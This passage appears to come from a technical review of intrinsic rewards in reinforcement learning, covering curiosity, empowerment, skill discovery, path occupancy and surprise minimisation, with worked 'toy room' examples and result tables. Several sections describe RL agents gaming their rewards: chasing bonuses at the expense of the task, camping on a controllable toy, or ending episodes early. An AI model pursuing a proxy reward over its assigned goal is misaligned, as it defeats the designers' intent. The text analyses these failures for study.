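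Learning progress avoids noise better, as the toy room suggests. So does disagreement, a method that trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Once all the models have seen enough static, they tend to make the same average guess, and the reward disappears. But Keller and colleagues point out that both methods give only temporary rewards. Any strategy the agent repeats eventually stops being rewarded, so these methods don't produce stable behaviour.

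Even without a television, curious agents can find trivial activities that earn reward. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tested agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-based puzzles, where they had to cross a series of rooms to reach a goal. ICM kept rewarding the agents for turning on the spot, and in larger environments they spent more of their time turning and less moving forward. Curiosity clearly helped with three or four rooms, but with six rooms the curious agents did little better than agents without it. Agents whose curiosity reward used an estimate of learning progress turned less and still solved the six-room version.

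Whether an agent gets too much reward or too little can depend on how much it sees. According to *Learning with AMIGo* (2020), an agent that sees a whole MiniGrid puzzle can easily predict the effect of one action, since usually only one number changes. The ICM reward may then vanish early in training and leave the agent without guidance. With novelty rewards, the full view instead produces too much reward, because each puzzle has a new layout and almost everything the agent sees counts as novel. The reward then no longer distinguishes useful behaviour from useless.

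### An alarm that may never ring

Even without a television or a limited view, an agent can earn the most curiosity reward by passing up the most useful information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this using an imaginary machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it has to make a permanent choice:

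- If it inspects the machine, it finds out whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then goes blank.
- If it plays, it doesn't find this out, but the display continues to show digits and random colours in response to its button presses.

The agent can listen for the alarm in both cases, and it already knows the rule that produces the digits and colours, so it can learn nothing from the display.

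To compare the choices, Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent could use its records to imitate those it would have had if it had acted differently. An agent that inspected the machine can, because it knows the display's rule. It can generate realistic digits and colours and copy in what it heard from the alarm. An agent that played can't recover the answer it skipped, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. In the worst case, the agent can only guess. Inspecting is therefore strictly more informative.

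Prediction error favours playing however much the agent discounts the future. Both choices initially produce 2 bits of surprise, but only an agent that plays gets another bit each time it later reads the display. Novelty also favours playing if the designer adds up the rewards over 64 steps or more. Over unlimited time, the total novelty reward is infinite and the average is 0 whatever the agent does, so all policies tie. Rewarding the agent for control has a similar problem, since the display responds only to an agent that plays.

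Information gain does better, since it favours inspecting whenever time is limited or the agent discounts future rewards. But with unlimited time and no discounting, every policy earns the same total, 2 bits, because even an agent that only listens eventually becomes almost certain.

Some rewards for changing one's beliefs can also favor learning less in small steps over learning more at once. Suppose four fair coins are hidden, and the agent can either see all four at once or see three of them one by one and never see the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 bits for the second. But another reward adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all 16 combinations. This reward is 15/8 for seeing all four coins at once and 1 for each coin seen separately, so the second option gives a total of 3.

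Viteri and colleagues also prove that total undiscounted information gain always increases when an agent explores strictly better by their standard, provided there are finitely many ways the world might be and the agent considers each of them possible. This doesn't conflict with Belikov's die, because their agent is learning which fixed set of rules governs the world, and it can't create new uncertainty about those rules by throwing a die. The results concern policies that maximise each reward exactly, so we can't infer from them how often real learning algorithms would find these policies. Better training wouldn't solve the problem, though, because an agent that became better at maximising prediction error would more reliably choose to play.

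### Curiosity as a bonus

In practice, designers often use curiosity as a bonus on top of a task reward:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is meant to help the agent find a rare task reward, but the agent may pursue the bonus at the expense of the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured how much bonuses change what agents do. They compared three bonuses: a count-based novelty reward, ICM, and a reward for choosing actions more randomly. They trained agents in five MiniGrid environments, with 10 runs for each combination of environment and method. They mainly picked environments that agents could learn without a bonus, so that they could compare behaviour with and without one.

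The bonuses often helped. Two puzzles required the agent to find a key and unlock a door. In the smaller one, agents without a bonus failed in 2 of 10 runs, while agents with the novelty bonus or ICM learned reliably. In the larger one, only agents with the novelty bonus ever succeeded. But in a map of four connected rooms, every bonus reduced the average task reward. Agents with ICM spent a lot of time exploring the first room and those next to it, and seldom found the room with the goal.

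Researchers have developed corrections that are meant to keep the benefits of a bonus without changing which policies are best. They build on an older method called potential-based shaping, which gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

When we add up these bonuses over an episode, with the usual discounting, the potential added at each step is subtracted at the next. If the potential is 0 at the end, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonuses add the same amount to every policy's return and the ranking of policies stays the same.

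Curiosity rewards don't usually have this form, because they depend on the agent's past and on how its model is changing. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended the method to cover such rewards and proved that their version preserves the set of optimal policies. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used a later version, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which they say works with any intrinsic reward.

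They measured how differently agents with and without a bonus distributed their time over the map. A score of 0 means no difference, and 2 means the two groups never visited the same squares.

| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Novelty with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Random actions | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
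| Random actions with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

GRM made agents behave more like agents without a bonus in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. It helped most in the two-door puzzle, where agents rewarded for random actions learned to open the first door but seemed to ignore the second. With GRM, they learned to open both, though they moved erratically.

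A high score in the table isn't necessarily bad, because the agents without a bonus often hadn't found the best policy. In the empty room, for example, agents rewarded for random actions scored 0.77 but took a more efficient route. The results also don't contradict the proofs, because GRM guarantees that the best policies remain the best, but not that an agent will find them in about 20 million steps of training.

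These corrections can't help an agent that has no task reward. They make the total bonus the same for every policy, so only the task reward determines which policy is best. If the task reward is always 0, every policy has the same return. In the toy room, a corrected curiosity reward would give the agent the same return for watching the screen, using the panel or standing in the corner. The agent might still do different things during training, when it has collected some bonuses and not yet lost them, but it would have no lasting reason to prefer any of them.

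### When stopping makes sense

Once novelty has run out, all policies can score equally, so it matters whether an inactive agent has run out of rewards or has learned that acting is pointless. Zebrafish larvae do something like the latter. In experiments described by Keller and colleagues, Mu and colleagues put larvae in a virtual arena where a moving pattern made it look to them as if they were drifting backwards. Normally, a fish can cancel out the drift by swimming forwards. When the experimenters disconnected the pattern from the fish's movements, swimming had no visible effect, and the fish eventually stopped trying. Biologists call this futility-induced passivity. With essential help from star-shaped support cells called astrocytes, the fish's brain appears to keep a running total of failed attempts and suppress swimming when the total gets high enough.

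Keller and colleagues built a simulated zebrafish and tried to reproduce this behaviour with intrinsic rewards. An agent that seeks prediction errors is a poor model of the fish because it is drawn to things it can't predict or control, whereas the fish gives up on them. Learning progress isn't ideal either, because its rewards fade, while the fish responds similarly each time it is in the same situation.

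Their alternative, 3M-Progress, uses two models of the world. The agent learns one in an environment where swimming moves it, and this model then stays fixed. The other keeps learning in the current environment. When the agent swims without moving, the models' predictions differ, because only the fixed one predicts movement. The reward depends on how large this difference is compared with its recent history. Keller and colleagues report that, among the methods they compared, only 3M-Progress produced stable switches between swimming and passivity like those of real fish. Activity inside the agent's network also closely matched recordings of the fish's neurons and astrocytes.

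The fixed model works like the expectations that keep Friston's animals out of the dark room. The agent can treat failed swimming as a meaningful event only because it keeps expecting swimming to work. Its designers supplied this expectation by choosing the environment where it first learned, so the experiment doesn't show that curiosity alone leads to sensible passivity.

Giving up makes sense for the fish because swimming uses energy and, as far as the fish can tell, achieves nothing. The agent in the toy room has a panel that still works, and stops only because it has nothing left to learn from the panel. We could tell these cases apart by changing the environment. If we reconnected the pattern to the fish's movements, a fish that had given up for good reason should start swimming again.

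To do this, it has to test the water occasionally, and real fish do alternate between swimming and resting. An agent that never moves can't discover that its situation has changed. If we installed a second panel on the other side of the toy room, an agent that had settled in the corner would never find out, because it can see only where it is standing.

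## Seeking control or variety: empowerment, skill discovery and path occupancy

An agent that seeks control has no reason to watch the screen in the toy room, since none of its actions affect the pictures. The best-known measure of control is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. They discuss the hypothesis that animals evolved a general preference for having options because natural selection gives too little feedback to prepare them for every situation separately.

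### Empowerment as channel capacity

The empowerment of a state *s* is

ℰ(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*),

where the maximum is over all the probability distributions from which the agent could draw its action. Information theorists call this quantity a channel capacity, meaning the most information that a channel can reliably carry each time it operates. The agent's action is the input to the channel, and its next observation is the output.

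If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. In the corner of the toy room, the agent can stay or walk to any of three other places. It can tell these four outcomes apart, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its empowerment is also 2 bits at the food. It is 2 bits at the screen too, because the agent can tell a picture from a wall but can't choose which picture it sees. At the panel, the agent can choose any of 16 settings or walk to one of the three other places, so its empowerment is log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits.

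If the reward at each step is the empowerment of the agent's current place and γ = 0.99, staying at the panel has a return of about 425, compared with 200 for staying anywhere else, so the agent settles at the panel. Empowerment measures only what the agent could do, so staying there and leaving the panel on one setting forever is an optimal policy.

Designers can avoid this by rewarding the influence that the agent actually exerts, which Belikov calls on-policy empowerment. In practice, they train a network to guess the action from its effect, as ICM does, and use the reward

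*r* = log *q*(*a* | *s*, *s*′) − log π(*a* | *s*).

Here *q* is the probability the network gives to the action the agent took, and π is the probability the agent's policy gave it. The reward is high when the action was hard to predict beforehand but easy to work out from its effect. An agent that always leaves the panel alone now earns 0 there, while one that stays and keeps choosing settings at random earns up to 4 bits a step.

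Places with high empowerment are often useful. Salge and colleagues describe a 10 × 10 maze where the agent's empowerment over five moves ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or between 11 and 46 reachable squares. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. It was generally higher in the middle than in the corners, but it also rose near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger was in the car. A taxi driver would need to go to the passenger and then the destination, although the calculation included no reward for delivering anyone. Both places stood out because the taxi could change something there that it couldn't change elsewhere, which is also why the panel stands out.

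The results depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Belikov describes an environment that shows 0 until the agent has taken two actions, then shows whether they were different. An agent that considers one action at a time and forgets the first has no measurable control, but considering both together gives it 1 bit. Looking further ahead can also make empowerment useless. Within two steps, the agent in the toy room can reach the same 19 observations from any starting place, so its two-step empowerment is 4.25 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to stay at the panel or leave the corner. Salge and colleagues use the name "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for this problem, in which an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

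Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In another grid that Salge and colleagues describe, a box raised empowerment around it only if the agent could both push it and see it. Empowerment was the same everywhere if the agent could push the box but not see it, and lower near the box if the agent couldn't push it, because the box was then an obstacle.

### Camping on a toy

Belikov calls the agent's behaviour at the panel "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. The attraction comes from mutual information, which is high when many different states could come next and the agent's action determines which one does. A toy with many settings meets both conditions. But this measure counts only the variety available from the current state, not the variety of everything the agent visits during its life, so an agent can score highly while moving among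 the same few states. For example, a robot could earn reward by filling a notebook with random symbols, because the page would later show which symbols it had chosen.

Belikov argues, partly by analogy, that changes to the agent are unlikely to fix this. Even people addicted to games eventually stop, which he attributes to limited resources rather than a better objective. The analogy doesn't prove that no reward could solve the problem, but the toy room shows why combining rewards might not help. If we add learning progress to empowerment, the agent investigates the whole room at first. Once it has nothing left to learn, the panel is again worth 2.25 bits a step more than anywhere else. If we add prediction error instead, which doesn't fade, the screen is worth 2 + 3 = 5 bits a step and the panel still only 4.25, so the agent leaves the panel to watch noise on the screen.

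Other agents could make camping harder by interfering with the toy, competing for it or changing the environment around it. But Belikov notes that this fails if the others behave predictably, or if each agent keeps to its own toy and leaves the others alone.

An agent can even maximize its control by interacting with another agent. Belikov imagines two agents that take turns sending a message and waiting for a reply. The first picks a message at random, and the second answers according to a fixed rule that gives each message a different reply. The first agent can't predict the reply before choosing its message, but can predict it perfectly afterwards. If there are 16 possible messages, it has 4 bits of control over what it hears. The second agent gets the same when it starts. Both have reached the maximum the channel allows, and could continue forever without telling each other anything useful.

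### Skills that differ only slightly

Control can also mean being able to produce several different behaviours on demand. In skill discovery, an agent learns a set of behaviours before anyone gives it a task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a popular method, known as DIAYN after the paper's title. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill *z* at random, and the agent receives *z* as an extra input to its policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess *z* from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

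*r* = log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*),

where *q* is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and *p* is the probability of drawing it.

With four equally likely skills, perfect guesses earn the agent 2 bits a step. In the toy room, it could achieve this by standing still in a different place for each skill, and one of the four skills would be doing nothing in the corner.

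Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference in states is enough to tell skills apart. They therefore maximise

*I*(*S*; *Z*) + *H*(*A* | *S*, *Z*).

The first term is the mutual information between states and skills, estimated from the discriminator's guesses. The second rewards acting as randomly as possible within each skill. This should push skills apart, since an agent that moves randomly near the boundary between two skills will often stray into states where the discriminator confuses them. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that, in a grid world, the best solution divides the squares evenly among the skills, and each skill spends equal time on all of its squares. In their experiments with simulated robots, agents learned to run, hop and do flips without any task reward. A four-legged robot called Ant learned to jump and to walk along curved paths, though never in a straight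 line.

Belikov shows how the objective can still have an uninteresting solution. Suppose an agent starts at the centre of a disc and observes its own position. It can give each skill a different slice of the disc. The discriminator can recognise the slice even if the agent stays close to the centre, and adding more skills may only make the slices thinner. Random actions push the agent outwards, but only until its slice is wide enough to contain these movements. With 8 skills, each slice is about 8 cm wide at 10 cm from the centre. If the agent's random movements are only a few millimetres long, it has little reason to go further, even if the disc is a kilometre across.

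In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found much the same with real learning algorithms. They trained DIAYN on Ant, representing skills as points on a plane instead of items on a list. The robot learned to hold various poses without going anywhere. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, agents trained with DIAYN or a related method called DADS ended up closer to their starting state than agents that acted at random.

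This happens because mutual information does not depend on scale. If the discriminator can infer *z* from the angle of a knee, walking across the room earns no extra reward, and it is harder to learn and less predictable. Park and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often got robots to walk by giving the discriminator only the robot's horizontal position, which builds in the kind of variety the designer wants. More training doesn't solve the problem. When Park and colleagues tested learned skills on a hurdles course, DIAYN's and DADS's scores fell as skill training continued.

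### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), makes large changes worth more than small ones. A network φ turns each state into a point in the same space as the skills, and the agent maximises the average of

(φ(*s*_T) − φ(*s*₀)) · *z*, subject to ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*y*)‖ ≤ ‖*x* − *y*‖ for all states *x* and *y*.

Here *s*₀ and *s*_T are the first and last states of the episode. The dot product is large when the agent has moved a long way in the direction of *z*. The constraint prevents φ from placing two points further apart than the states they represent. An agent that only bends its knee can earn very little, and one that ends exactly where it started earns 0.

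On Ant and a simulated humanoid, LSD covered more ground than every method Park and colleagues compared it with, including those given hints about position. They also tested whether agents could reuse their skills to reach unfamiliar goals. In a simple environment where the agent was a point on a plane, they trained it in episodes of 10 steps, then gave it 100 steps to reach a random goal up to 80 units away along each axis. LSD agents succeeded 92% of the time without further training, compared with 5% for ordinary DIAYN and 15% for a modified version.

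LSD also removes the reward for fiddling with a toy. Its objective adds up the changes in φ at each step, so an agent that turns a dial from 1 to 16 and back again loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Because LSD changes only the agent's reward, it counts against Belikov's view that only the environment can prevent camping. But the designer has to decide what counts as distance, which reintroduces the meaning that a strictly intrinsic reward excludes. Park and colleagues concede that their constraint may not produce dynamic behaviour when an agent sees only images, since the distance between two images can have little to do with what has happened. Their agents with continuous skills also learned mainly to travel as far as possible, so their skills differed mostly in direction.

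Later methods change the measure of distance. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) warns that maximising ordinary distance can lead to trivial behaviour, because the agent picks whatever is easiest to move. It uses a learned distance that is larger for harder changes. *METRA* (2023) uses the number of steps needed to get between states, which avoids comparing pixels. This would make little difference in the toy room, since every place is one step from every other. An agent that travels far may also disturb things along the way, so *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills to control particular variables with few side effects. Its approach also works with distance-based methods.

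### Occupying paths

The maximum occupancy principle, the entropy-based reward that Moreno-Bote and colleagues discuss, makes variety itself the goal. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state under a policy π as

*V*(*s*) = E[Σ γᵗ (α *H*(*A* | *s*ₜ) + β *H*(*S*′ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ))],

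where the sum runs over all future steps, starting from *s*. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second how unpredictable the next state is after an action. The numbers α and β set their weights. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure that gives more credit for rarer paths, changes smoothly with their probability and adds up over successive steps.

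The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

exp[(β *H*(*S*′ | *s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*S*′)])/α],

so it favours actions that lead to places with many future options but rarely rules any out. Empowerment treats unpredictability in the opposite way. It subtracts the entropy that remains after an action, whereas occupancy adds it if β is positive and ignores it if β is 0.

We can solve these equations for the toy room with α = 1 and γ = 0.99, and compare the results with an agent that picks among its available actions with equal probability:

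| Policy | Time at the panel | Time at the screen | Time in the corner | Time at the food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 61% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Occupancy, β = 0 | 98% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Occupancy, β = 1 | 84% | 13% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

With β = 0, the occupancy agent leaves the panel only about once every 70 steps and presses settings at random the rest of the time. This is also the best policy for on-policy empowerment, because in this room every observation reveals the action that led to it. Seeking variety makes the agent camp at the panel more than it would by acting at random, because the panel offers the most actions. *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle* presents the same attraction more favourably, reporting that occupancy agents were drawn to objects they could play with or use as tools to reach more space.

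With β = 1, random pictures also count as variety, and the agent spends more than twenty times as long at the screen. The same effect produces what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a basic form of altruism in an experiment where an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1, because the pet's movements then added to the entropy of the next state. The agent gave up some variety in its own actions to keep it open. The formula doesn't distinguish a pet from any other source of randomness, so the agent would do the same for a randomly moving machine.

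### The cartpole and the grid

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared occupancy with empowerment and expected free energy on a cartpole, a cart on a track with a hinged pole on top. The agent pushes the cart left or right. In their version, the agent entered an absorbing state if the pole tilted more than 36° or the cart reached the end of the track.

The occupancy agent used much of the track and kept swinging the pole from side to side, which they describe as dancing. The empowerment agent looked three steps ahead and held the pole almost upright. Its actions have the most influence there because an upright pole is in unstable equilibrium, and a small push determines which way it falls. The free-energy agent also avoided large angles, although it looked 200 steps ahead. In a grid with rooms and food, the empowerment and free-energy agents again kept to a small part of the available space.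 Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz had already reported this pattern in the same two kinds of environment in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (2023).

The free-energy agent's lack of variety follows from its objective. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in the version they used, the best policy is deterministic except when several actions tie. If the environment is also deterministic and the agent discounts the future over an infinite horizon, minimising expected free energy is equivalent to maximising a reward of 1 for every step outside an absorbing state and 0 for every step inside one. Once such an agent has found a safe routine, it gains nothing by varying it. If nothing could kill the agent, every policy would earn the same return.

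*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) repeated the comparison in a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. The food came and went at random, and agents had to visit a corner to find out whether it had food. The free-energy agent settled near one source, where it could both eat and resolve its uncertainty. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, while the occupancy agent travelled between the two.

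Making a free-energy agent's choices more random makes its behavior more variable, but it then dies sooner. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote therefore chose a setting at which its actions were about as random as the occupancy agent's and its lifespan was comparable. The occupancy agent still made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the free-energy agent. Added randomness alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The occupancy agent also took account of where its random choices would lead.

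The result for empowerment is weaker because that agent looked only five steps ahead and the food sources were eight steps apart, so from one source it couldn't take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't test a longer horizon because it would have needed much more computation. They also expect that free-energy agents would explore more widely if there were uncertainty in more places. In all these comparisons, variety of behaviour was the main standard of success, which favours the only one of the three objectives that directly maximises it.

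### When variety is a random walk

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that in open space, where the options are the same everywhere, the best way to occupy paths is to choose each available action with equal probability at every step. The result is a random walk, which is an inefficient way to travel. After 10,000 one-metre steps in random directions, a walker is typically only about 100 metres from where it started.

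An agent that has learned nothing can already behave like this, so a designer who hoped for skills or exploration would call the policy degenerate. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues would not, because they regard variability as a goal of behaviour in itself. But even by their standard, the interesting behaviour comes from the obstacles. According to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, Kiefer argues that occupancy and active inference differ mainly in how they include the constraint that keeps the agent alive. This constraint is an explicit preference in active inference but implicit in occupancy, since a dead agent has no more paths to occupy. The cartpole agent has to time its pushes because the pole might fall too far. If the pole could swing all the way round and the track never ended, pushing the cart at random would be optimal.

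## Disturbance as a remedy: surprise minimisation in unstable environments

The cartpole agent has to act because gravity pulls the pole down, whatever the agent's objective is. A similar pressure might keep an agent that minimises surprise out of the dark room. Doing nothing keeps the agent's observations predictable only if its environment is stable. If falling blocks, wind or enemies keep changing what it observes, it has to counteract them. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method called surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. A later version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021.

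### How SMiRL works

The surprise-minimising agent in the toy room predicted its next observation from its latest action. A SMiRL agent instead keeps a record of the states it has seen, and its reward depends on how familiar the next one is. Each episode counts as a separate lifetime with a new record. At every step:

1. The program fits a probability density *p*_θ to the states recorded so far. Here θ stands for the density's parameters, such as averages.
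2. The policy chooses an action from the current state, θ and the time step *t*.
3. The environment moves to a new state *s*′, and the agent receives the reward *r* = log *p*_θ(*s*′).
4. The program adds *s*′ to the record.

After the episode, the program discards the record and improves the policy with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

SMiRL rewards sameness more than predictability. An agent that alternates between the corner and the food always knows what it will see next, but each view makes up only half of its record, so each still counts as surprising and the agent's reward is about −1 bit per step.

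In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues treat each square of the board separately and record how often it has been full. A square that is full half the time adds 1 bit of surprise per step, and a square that is never full adds none. On their 40-square board, the agent's surprise is 40 bits per step if every square is full half the time, but only 8 bits if it keeps the upper 32 squares empty and only the lower 8 are full half the time. The reward has no term for clearing rows, but clearing them is a good way to increase it.

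### Why the policy needs the density's parameters

Suppose two agents in the toy room are both standing at the food after 21 observations. One has seen the wall 20 times and the food once, and the other has seen only the food. If the density starts as though the agent had already seen each of the 26 possible observations once, the agents' next rewards are:

| Record so far | Reward for staying at the food | Reward for walking to the corner |
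|---|---|---|
| Wall 20 times, food once | −4.6 bits | −1.2 bits |
| Food 21 times | −1.1 bits | −5.6 bits |

The two agents are in the same place and have the same choices, but they earn different rewards for those choices. A policy that received only the agent's current place would have to treat the two agents alike.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property). SMiRL restores this property by including θ and *t* in the state. The time step matters because a new observation changes a short record more than a long one. If the food makes up half of the record, seeing it again raises its share to 67% when the record has 2 observations, but only to 50.2% when it has 200.

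With this information, the agent can also learn to accept surprise now to reduce it later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of building a house in changeable weather. Building produces unfamiliar states, but the finished house keeps the weather out.

### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues claim that the best objective depends on the environment. In a static world, an agent can minimise surprise by doing nothing, while an agent that seeks novelty has to go and find it. In an unstable environment, states become more varied unless the agent prevents it, so a novelty-seeking agent can just watch, while a surprise-minimising agent has to learn skills that preserve order. The researchers argue that natural environments are unstable and that common benchmarks are unrealistically static.

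We can make the toy room unstable by shaking its floor, which throws the agent into one of the four places at random at every step unless the agent is at the panel and presses setting 7. An inactive agent's surprise then averages about 2.75 bits a step. An agent that keeps pressing 7 once it reaches the panel brings its surprise close to 0, so inaction is no longer the best policy for SMiRL. However, an agent that seeks surprise can now get about 2.75 bits a step without acting.

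Disturbance works as a remedy only if the agent can control it and has no easy way to escape it. If no button stopped the shaking, the agent could do little to reduce its surprise. If the corner stayed still while the rest of the floor shook, the agent would walk there and stay. The house has the same weakness, because once it is finished, its owner can sit inside and do nothing.

### Tetris, Doom and a falling robot

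Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL without any task reward in several environments with a built-in source of disorder:

| Environment | Disturbance | What SMiRL agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | New blocks keep arriving | To clear rows |
| TakeCover, a scenario in the game *Doom* | Enemies throw fireballs | To dodge |
| HauntedHouse | Enemies chase the agent | To reach a room that the enemies can't enter |
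| Cliff | A simulated humanoid starts at the edge, moving forward at 1 m/s | To brace against the ground |
| Treadmill | The floor carries the humanoid backwards at 1 m/s | To jump forward |
| Pedestal | Random forces and flying boxes hit the humanoid | To keep its balance |

Experiments in Tetris and *Doom* compared SMiRL with ICM and random network distillation (RND), the two curiosity methods that can get stuck on noise, using 6 random seeds (independent training runs). SMiRL agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly. ICM agents built ever more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores got worse as training went on. This supports the claim that novelty is a poor guide in Tetris, although the ICM agents used the blocks to create more novelty than the game supplied, rather than just watching.

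The humanoid experiments used 12 seeds. Pedestal is the most demanding of them because the agent has to keep reacting to new forces, whereas on the cliff it can brace once and then hold still. HauntedHouse also ends in safety and inaction, but the agent must first go through unfamiliar hallways and doors, so the task tests whether a SMiRL agent can tolerate early surprise. Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL there only with count-based novelty bonuses, so the result doesn't show how ICM or RND would have done.

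For some tests, Berseth and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a few numbers, and fitted the density to those numbers. Agents usually learned faster this way, and on the treadmill they became substantially better at staying on. The autoencoder's training carries over between episodes, but the density is still reset for each one.

### The relative entropy gap

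To measure how unstable an environment is, Berseth and colleagues compare the entropy of the states that three agents visit. One minimises surprise, one seeks novelty using RND, and one acts at random. The relative entropy gap is

gap = (*H*_SMiRL − *H*_random) + (*H*_RND − *H*_random).

The first bracket is usually negative and the second usually positive, so the gap is negative if SMiRL reduces entropy by more than RND increases it. A negative gap indicates an unstable environment. With 3 seeds per environment, the gap was −10.4 in Tetris, −43.4 in DefendTheLine, a *Doom* scenario in which enemies also advance on the player, and 14.3 in the Atari game *Berzerk*.

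The sums in the paper's main table are correct, but three rows disagree with the more detailed table in its appendix:

| Environment | Gap in the main table | Gap from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| TakeCover | −8.5 | −6.1 |
| DefendTheLine | −43.4 | −43.6 |
| *River Raid* (Atari) | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The TakeCover difference looks like a sign error. SMiRL changed the entropy by −7.3. Adding −1.2 for RND gives −8.5, but the appendix lists RND's figure as +1.2, which gives −6.1. None of the three corrections changes the sign of a gap, so each environment keeps its classification.

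The gap is less useful as a forecast, because a designer has to train both agents to calculate it, and the result depends on how well they learned. It also uses a random agent as its baseline instead of an inactive one. A random agent in a motionless maze creates variety by walking around, so its entropy doesn't show how much the environment changes by itself. Gap sizes are also hard to compare between games, because a screen with thousands of pixels can gain or lose more entropy than a board with 40 squares.

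### Representation, resets and exploration

What counts as surprising depends on how the designer describes the state. If the density model treats every pixel separately, a large flickering wall contributes more surprise than a small enemy in the distance. The agent may also avoid surprise by looking away. *Information is Power* (2021) addresses this problem in an environment with two rooms, where particles keep moving while the agent can't see them. Its method, belief entropy minimisation, rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about the hidden state of the world. Looking away doesn't help, because the agent becomes less certain where the particles are. The agent has to find them, and gains more if it can also control them. This works only if the agent's model represents the particles and tracks its growing uncertainty about them.

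Resets cause a different problem because they can reward an agent for dying. In Tetris, the reward is the log-probability of the board, which is never above 0, so a longer game usually means a lower total reward. Berseth and colleagues found that agents tried to end their episodes early. They prevented this with a "god mode", in which the player can't be killed, and with soft resets, which restart the game after a death but continue the episode. In these experiments, an unstable environment was not enough to make agents value survival; the designers also had to stop death from ending the episode.

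SMiRL also gives an agent little help in finding the behaviour it rewards. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't inherently encourage exploration any more than other reward functions do. A trained agent may search for something that will reduce its surprise, but only after it has learned that searching works. In the shaking toy room, an agent has to press setting 7 by chance before it can learn that doing so stops the floor from shaking.

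### Surprise as an addition to a task reward

Berseth and colleagues also used SMiRL alongside a task reward. To teach the humanoid to walk at 1 m/s, they rewarded it for moving at that speed and added the SMiRL reward to discourage falls. They could also initialise the density with examples of walking, so that walking was familiar from the start. This gives the agent expectations, much as evolution does in Friston's reply to the dark room objection. They report that combining the rewards sped up learning and reduced falls.

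*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight thirsty mice with simulated agents in an arena where a robot predator blew air at any animal it caught. The mice reached the water without being caught in 86% of runs, and the agents did so in about 80%. However, the mice paused near the entrance in about 28% of runs, and the standard agents never did.

Han and colleagues added a SMiRL reward in the hope that agents would learn to wait, but the agents didn't. The researchers think this is because SMiRL penalises all surprises alike, including a welcome move from danger to safety. It worked better to penalise situations in which the agent's estimates of its available actions varied widely. This penalty produced pauses in about 32% of runs when combined with a change that made the agent learn more from being caught.

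Han and colleagues replaced SMiRL's density estimate with the error in the agent's prediction of the next state, because estimating a density was too difficult in this environment. This error can't be negative, so if the agent is penalised for it, every extra step can only add to the total penalty. Waiting at the entrance would therefore bring a larger total penalty than running to the water, which may be another reason why the agents didn't wait. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign from the description in the text, and would reward surprise if used as printed.

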